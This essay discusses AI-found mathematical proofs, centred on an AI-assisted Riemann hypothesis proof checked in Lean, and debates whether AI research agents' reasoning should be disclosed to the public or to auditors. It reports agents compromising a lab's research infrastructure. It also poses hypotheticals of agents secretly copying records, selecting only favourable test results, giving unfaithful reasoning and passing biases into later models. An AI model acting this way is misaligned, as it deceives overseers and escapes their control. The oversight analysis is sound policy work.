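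This argument is weaker than the one about ideas. A mathematician who runs con-leche does not have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, and can study the checker, which is far shorter than the proof. Mathematicians also rely on each other to check long proofs written by people. The first proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled well over 10,000 journal pages, and hardly anyone has checked it alone. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields.

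The opposing view is that the checks have established the theorem and the explanation can come later. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available and expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". All of them, including the limit of √*x* × ln *x* / 8π on the error in counting primes, are now theorems that people can use without understanding Alpöge's proof.

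A rival proof shows that a readable argument can still be wrong. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), a group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole proof depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the draft assumed what it set out to prove.

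De Toffoli and Duede regard an intelligible argument that fails to establish its conclusion as at least as serious a problem as an unintelligible proof. They want both intelligibility and correctness. The case against them is mainly that checking can come before full understanding, as it did in an earlier example. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs and asked for help checking it. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through a jungle. However, he had written that proof himself and could explain its ideas, whereas Alpöge's proof has much less human understanding behind it.

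Both sides accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that people need an explanation of the proof. They disagree about whether the problem is solved before people have that explanation, and so about who deserves credit for solving it.

### Tao's case for rewarding explanation

In August, three months before the announcement, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. He thinks mathematicians should regard such a proof as incomplete.

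Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally they work it into the standard theory of the field, often with a better proof. Prestige goes mostly to whoever finishes the first stage. That did little harm as long as the person who solved a hard problem usually also invented a technique, taught it to students and explained it to colleagues, because rewarding the solution also rewarded this other work.

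An AI system can complete the first stage without the others. If mathematicians keep rewarding that stage most, proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify, explain or use them. Tao therefore wants more credit for "proof digestion", which includes exposition, refereeing and the slow work of fitting a result into the rest of mathematics. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes that "motivated explanations" earn academic credit comparable to what a new proof of an open problem has earned.

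Explanations are harder to judge than Lean proofs, which a checker either accepts or rejects. Tao acknowledges this and adds that an explanation can be too polished. People who write up their own proofs tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. If universities rewarded explanations, some people would use AI to produce smooth ones in bulk.

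Tao's safeguard is that acceptance depends on other mathematicians using the result, which authors and their software cannot bring about alone. This is plausible, but it relies on specialists who are already overworked. Proposals to make an explanation a condition of publication would also have to settle what that explanation should contain.

### What people understood by early December 2026

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them and put the Riemann proof last. The proof appeared to draw on a great deal of modern number theory. Tao expected that understanding it would take some time but noted that at least a human author was available to help.

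Alpöge's note does give one clue to the argument, which is that it derives from a method of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a setting where the problem reduces to counting an equation's solutions. It constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

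Calculus makes a polynomial's repeated zeros easy to recognise, because the derivative is zero there too. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so nobody could simply transfer the method to the original problem. According to Alpöge, the new proof replaces each repetition with an operation called a theta lift and chains many of these together. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*, which would be about 1,000 operations for primes up to a million. This gives specialists a starting point, but it does not show why the chain works.

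Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, set out to write a readable account with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had grown to 265 pages. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the account derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses. The Lean code supports the argument, but the account does not prove any of the thirteen outright.

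On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading the readable edition would take nine months of full-time work, compared with 42 years for the original proof. The next day, Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, which all accepted it. The shorter proof supports Alpöge's prediction that the proof would become much simpler, since more than 98% of the original lines turned out to be unnecessary.

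McBurnett lists several aids for readers made by other people: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola identifies the steps taken on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive map linking the argument to individual lines of code. The map is especially useful because AI systems drafted much of the explanatory text, which could sound plausible but misdescribe the proof. Readers can use the map to check a paragraph against the relevant lines.

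Within ten days of the announcement, Axiom had also extended the method to a wider family of problems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that it has not proved in Lean. The extension complicates De Toffoli and Duede's view that mathematicians need an intelligible proof to make further progress, because a company with AI tools built on the argument while most number theorists were still trying to follow it.

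Length may be only part of the difficulty. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results cited in AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The citations in different AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on the more complex propositions. If this also holds for advanced mathematics, AI proofs will often take routes that specialists would not have expected. But Euclid's geometry is very different from modern number theory, and a proof that takes an unfamiliar route can still be clear.

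Four days after the announcement, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By the end of November, mathematicians had a shorter proof and several partial guides, but each written account on McBurnett's list was an outline or still took some of its steps from the Lean code.

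## Whether AI designers should be required to show their reasoning

By the time Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, mathematicians had spent months drafting rules for results found by machines. Companies that build AI systems faced a similar problem in their own research, where AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files) now help design the next models. In both fields, people want to know how an automated designer worked as well as what it produced. For anyone who uses the product, the designer's work is part of its development, and a full record would include the prompts, the failed attempts and whatever the model wrote along the way.

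### What mathematicians have asked for

In June 2026 a working group of sixteen scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, complains in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that technology companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods.

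The group asks mathematicians to disclose in each paper which automated tools and computing resources they used. Human authors keep sole responsibility for the argument and the citations, even if a machine found the proof. The group suggests to professional societies that standards for machine-found results "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments", along with formal verification where appropriate.

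"We used Claude" might satisfy the wording of a disclosure requirement, but it would give other mathematicians almost no information. Requiring a human description is much more demanding. The Riemann proof would probably have failed that requirement when it was released, because specialists could not follow Alpöge's four-page note.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University responded with *A Modest Proposal* (2026), which argues that anyone who gets a result from AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. Woit wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when. Other mathematicians could then adopt the methods, and journals could treat a result differently if someone had merely typed "solve problem X". The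 dates would also help to settle who deserved credit, because OpenAI had started work after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge, who had spent a year on the problem with Tristan Buckmaster, using some help from AI.

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result but called it "a major problem" that OpenAI's model was internal and not generally accessible. This limits what Woit's proposal could achieve, because even if OpenAI published every prompt, nobody outside the company could run them.

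Later that month the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) issued detailed recommendations. OpenAI had approached some of the group's nine members about joining an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members take no payment and are free to criticise OpenAI in public.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) separates results that some mathematician fully understands from results that nobody understands yet. It recommends that mathematicians publish the first kind in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. For the second kind, the AI company should release the model's name, the prompts, a full or summarised chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also write the proof up readably, formalise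 it as far as possible, and help pay for the work of understanding it. AGMAI would prefer companies not to test unreleased models on advanced problems.

The group also wants companies that release many results at once to reveal how they chose the problems, and how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. Suppose a company publishes 20 solutions. If its model attempted 25 problems, mathematicians should expect it to solve most similar ones, but not if it attempted 5,000. The 20 proofs could be identical in both cases, so mathematicians could only tell the difference from a record of the process.

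### AI agents in the laboratories

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports these November figures, cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so the rise may only reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

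These agents already influence later models. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

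Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's estimate. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Outsiders therefore rely partly on AI judgments to learn how much of the research AI does.

In its September report, OpenAI argues that governments should require companies to track in public their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The report's figures cover how long agents run, how many experiments researchers do and how often agents succeed, but not how an agent reached any particular decision. OpenAI admits that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and promises to slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe. In July, it paused some training for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research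 infrastructure. But OpenAI does not promise in the report to keep models' reasoning readable, although Korbak and colleagues had asked companies in 2025 to consider how their development decisions might make it less readable.

Outside assessors can see more. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

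That explanation is uncertain. The Rundown AI points out that METR did not run a controlled experiment and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What the American bills would open

OpenAI publishes its figures voluntarily, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

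| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Main demand on companies |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards before using a model, even internally |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents, with no binding federal safety standards |

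*Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which summarises the July version of that bill, is the source for the framework and incident reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the source for the rest. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three bills would require a company to publish a model's reasoning or keep it readable.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring AI designers to show their reasoning. Its sponsors released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim reads this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The provision might also let CAISI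 require readable reasoning if officials decided that nobody could oversee an agent without it. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time given that OpenAI's estimated success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### The case for a requirement

Tests and specifications leave things out. An engineer might ask an agent for a program that sorts a list, and specify only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass every test, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Anyone would notice this omission the first time they used the program, but they might not notice that a program for medical records also copies the records somewhere else. If the agent had written "nothing forbids keeping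 a copy" in its reasoning, a reader would have found the gap at once.

If the finished product is a program someone can read, a reviewer could find the copying in its code, which is better evidence than anything the agent wrote about it. Inspecting the product is much less helpful when it is a large neural network, because reviewers cannot find a fault by reading its parameters. The record of how an agent chose the data and the tests may then be the only readable evidence of what went wrong.

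An AI designer can also pass its faults on to the models it designs. For example, an agent that selects training examples for the next model might remove a tenth of those in which a model admits a mistake, because its evaluator gives confident answers higher scores. If each new model removes a tenth of the remaining examples, only 59% will be left after five generations (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A reviewer who compared any model's training examples with its predecessor's would see only a 10% drop in examples of this kind.

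A reliabilist would answer that the company should test whether each finished model admits its mistakes, wherever the fault came from. This works for faults somebody has thought to measure. It also depends on who writes the test, since an agent that prefers confident answers could build the same preference into the test. Tests by outsiders would be a good safeguard, and they don't require anyone to read the designer's reasoning. The reasoning is more useful for discovering which tests to write.

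The argument from responsibility is that someone has to answer for a design, and people cannot answer for what they do not understand. AGMAI describes this as a long-standing norm in mathematics, where authors are expected to understand their argument, check it and take full responsibility for it. The usual reply is that responsibility does not require understanding. For example, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether or not anyone at the company could have explained them. That liability would give developers a strong motive to be careful.

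But compensation doesn't repair the system. To prevent more crashes like those of the Boeing 737 Max, engineers had to know that the design relied on a single sensor. When a design could do serious harm, liability therefore seems useful but a poor replacement for understanding the design.

The last argument is about skill. The Leiden Declaration warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of mathematics. There are signs of a similar change inside OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 because agents are good at this kind of repair, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI rightly reports this as the removal of a bottleneck, but it also means that fewer people practise finding faults, a skill they may need when an agent gets something wrong.

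Publishing the agents' reasoning would not bring the practice back, though, because people learn to find faults by finding them, and they learn nothing from reasoning they don't read. Training and funding would do more. AGMAI wants companies to fund the work of understanding their results, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives priority to training and funding students and early-career mathematicians. The loss of practice is therefore a good reason to keep people in the work, but it only weakly supports a disclosure rule.

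### The case against

If a specification is complete and a machine has checked the result against it, how the result was found doesn't matter. One reader of Woit's proposal asked whether someone who disproves a conjecture with a counterexample that everyone can verify must also explain how they found it. Another, Andrew, imagined a mathematician who fills notebooks for years and then has the right idea while putting the bins out. Nobody expects that mathematician to make the inspiration repeatable, so why expect it of a machine? In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) similarly hold that results must be correct and verifiable regardless of the tool used.

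Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand what the new tools are and how to respond to them, and was not asking for repeatability. That is a fair reason to publish the process, but not a reason to doubt the theorem without it. Keeping a record is also more practical for a company, which can save a model's prompts and outputs automatically, than for a mathematician, who can't log everything that led to an idea.

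The objection applies only to designs that can be checked against an exact specification, such as a 3SUM algorithm, and these are a small part of what AI designs. Nobody can state exactly what a good language model has to do, so no check could show that an agent had built one correctly.

Another objection is that readable methods may perform worse. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left out slightly faster algorithms because they were much more complicated. But Herrmann and Pallez wrote a readable packing rule that beat the evolved rules it replaced, so readable methods sometimes perform as well or better. The possible loss is larger for a designer. A rule that agents must reason in ordinary text could exclude systems like Astra, which reportedly does more of its work between one written word and the next. If such a system would find a medical treatment a year sooner, the rule would make patients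 wait an extra year for it.

A company could avoid much of this drawback by using its less readable models for work whose output others can check completely, such as formal proofs, and readable ones for work such as choosing training data. Nobody yet knows how much using readable models would slow the latter, but a modest delay would be worth accepting because mistakes in it could spread to every later model.

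The reasoning may also be unfaithful, and the experiments with planted hints show that models often leave out what influenced them. A rule that rewarded reassuring reasoning would make this worse. But an agent has to run commands, edit files and start experiments, and the company can log these actions as evidence that doesn't rely on the agent's description.

Suppose an agent tries 40 changes to a training method, none of which has any real effect. It tests each one at the usual 5% threshold and reports only the best result. The chance that at least one useless change looks like an improvement is

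1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

if the tests are independent. The report of the successful test may be accurate in every detail, but a reader who sees 40 runs in the log will know not to trust it. A requirement that covered logs and discarded attempts, with the chain of thought as a supplement, would therefore survive most of this objection. It could still miss an intention that never led to a visible action.

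The volume of AI output also makes inspection difficult. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. If it took ten minutes to read what an agent did in an hour, each researcher would spend more than seven and a half hours a day reading. Reading the 17-million-line Riemann proof would take a career.

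Auditors could read a random sample instead. If they read 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and agents cheated in 1,000 of the 100,000, the auditors would almost certainly see at least one case. If agents cheated in only five sessions, the chance of seeing any would be about 5%. Sampling can therefore detect frequent cheating but will usually miss rare cases. Another AI model could read every session, although one built by the same company might share the designer's blind spots. People would need to check its reports against sessions they had read themselves.

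Finally, disclosure can reveal secrets. Competitors can train models on published reasoning, and a log of an agent's work might expose a company's research plans or a weakness in its security. OpenAI says it has to balance openness against protecting this kind of information. This is a much stronger objection to publishing the records than to showing them to a few people who must keep them confidential.

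A strict rule could also be hard to enforce. Alfes and colleagues warn that blanket bans on AI in mathematics might push its use into "opaque settings". A heavy duty to disclose could similarly lead someone who took only one idea from a model not to mention it, since the omission would be easy.

### Showing the reasoning only to auditors

A rule could require companies to open their agents' reasoning and logs only to outside auditors. This would protect secrets and put less pressure on companies to train away reasoning that might embarrass them in front of customers.

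METR, for example, had such access when it assessed Anthropic. To explain why the company's models were improving faster, it could use evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

But readers have to take the explanation partly on trust, and other researchers can't properly test it without the redacted evidence. A second auditor with the same access could check the explanation without making the evidence public.

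The auditors' independence matters too. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that hires its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. Companies could not do this with the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, but those evaluators would have to understand the systems as well as the companies' own staff do.

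The rule would achieve much less in mathematics. An auditor could examine the dates and prompts behind the Navier–Stokes result and report on who deserved credit, but the methods would stay secret, and Woit wanted other mathematicians to be able to use them.

### Requiring it only where nobody can fully check the result

A different rule would exempt designs that others can check completely. Claude would not have to explain the 16 million tokens that led to the 3SUM algorithm, because anyone can check the proof. The packing rule c12 would be exempt only if its owner limited its use to the mix of parcels they had measured it on. Agents that choose training data would never be exempt, because their specification is always incomplete. Companies could avoid the requirement by writing better specifications and proofs, which would be a welcome side effect.

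The difficulty is deciding what counts as fully checked. The engineer with the sorting program thought the specification was complete. A designer, or a company in a hurry, would often think the same, so someone else should decide.

AGMAI instead bases its recommendations on whether a person understands the result, so they would still require the prompts and a chain of thought for a proof that Lean has accepted but nobody understands. The two rules treat the original Riemann proof in opposite ways because they serve different purposes. People who want to rely on the theorem need only the check, while mathematicians who want to learn from it need an explanation, which the prompts might help them a little to find.

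Combining this rule with access for auditors makes sense for AI agents that help build other models. Nobody can fully check the product, so the company should have to keep the record of its design and let auditors read all of it. The case for publishing the whole record is much weaker, because publication would expose secrets and few members of the public could use the record. Companies could still publish totals, such as how many experiments an agent ran before it reported a success.

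### A human explanation before use

The strictest of the weaker rules would require a person to explain a design in writing before anyone used it. The Leiden group suggested describing central arguments, and this rule would make doing so a condition of use. France has a rule with a similar aim, which bars public decisions based solely on algorithms that revise themselves without official control.

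The rule would be too strict if it applied to every result. Mathematicians would have to stop using the hundreds of theorems that depend on the Riemann hypothesis until somebody could explain the proof, even though the checks already show that the theorems are true. Agents in a laboratory could work only as fast as people could understand what they were doing. This would delay harmless repairs and urgent security fixes, though some supporters of human oversight would consider the slower pace an advantage.

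The rule is more reasonable for a few important changes, such as a new way of selecting training data or a change to the software that monitors the agents. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer pastes Claude's summary into a form, the company will have an explanation on file that is presented as human but that nobody has thought about. A better test would be to ask the engineer to predict what would happen if someone removed the repair or ran the pipeline on different data, and then to check the prediction by trying it.
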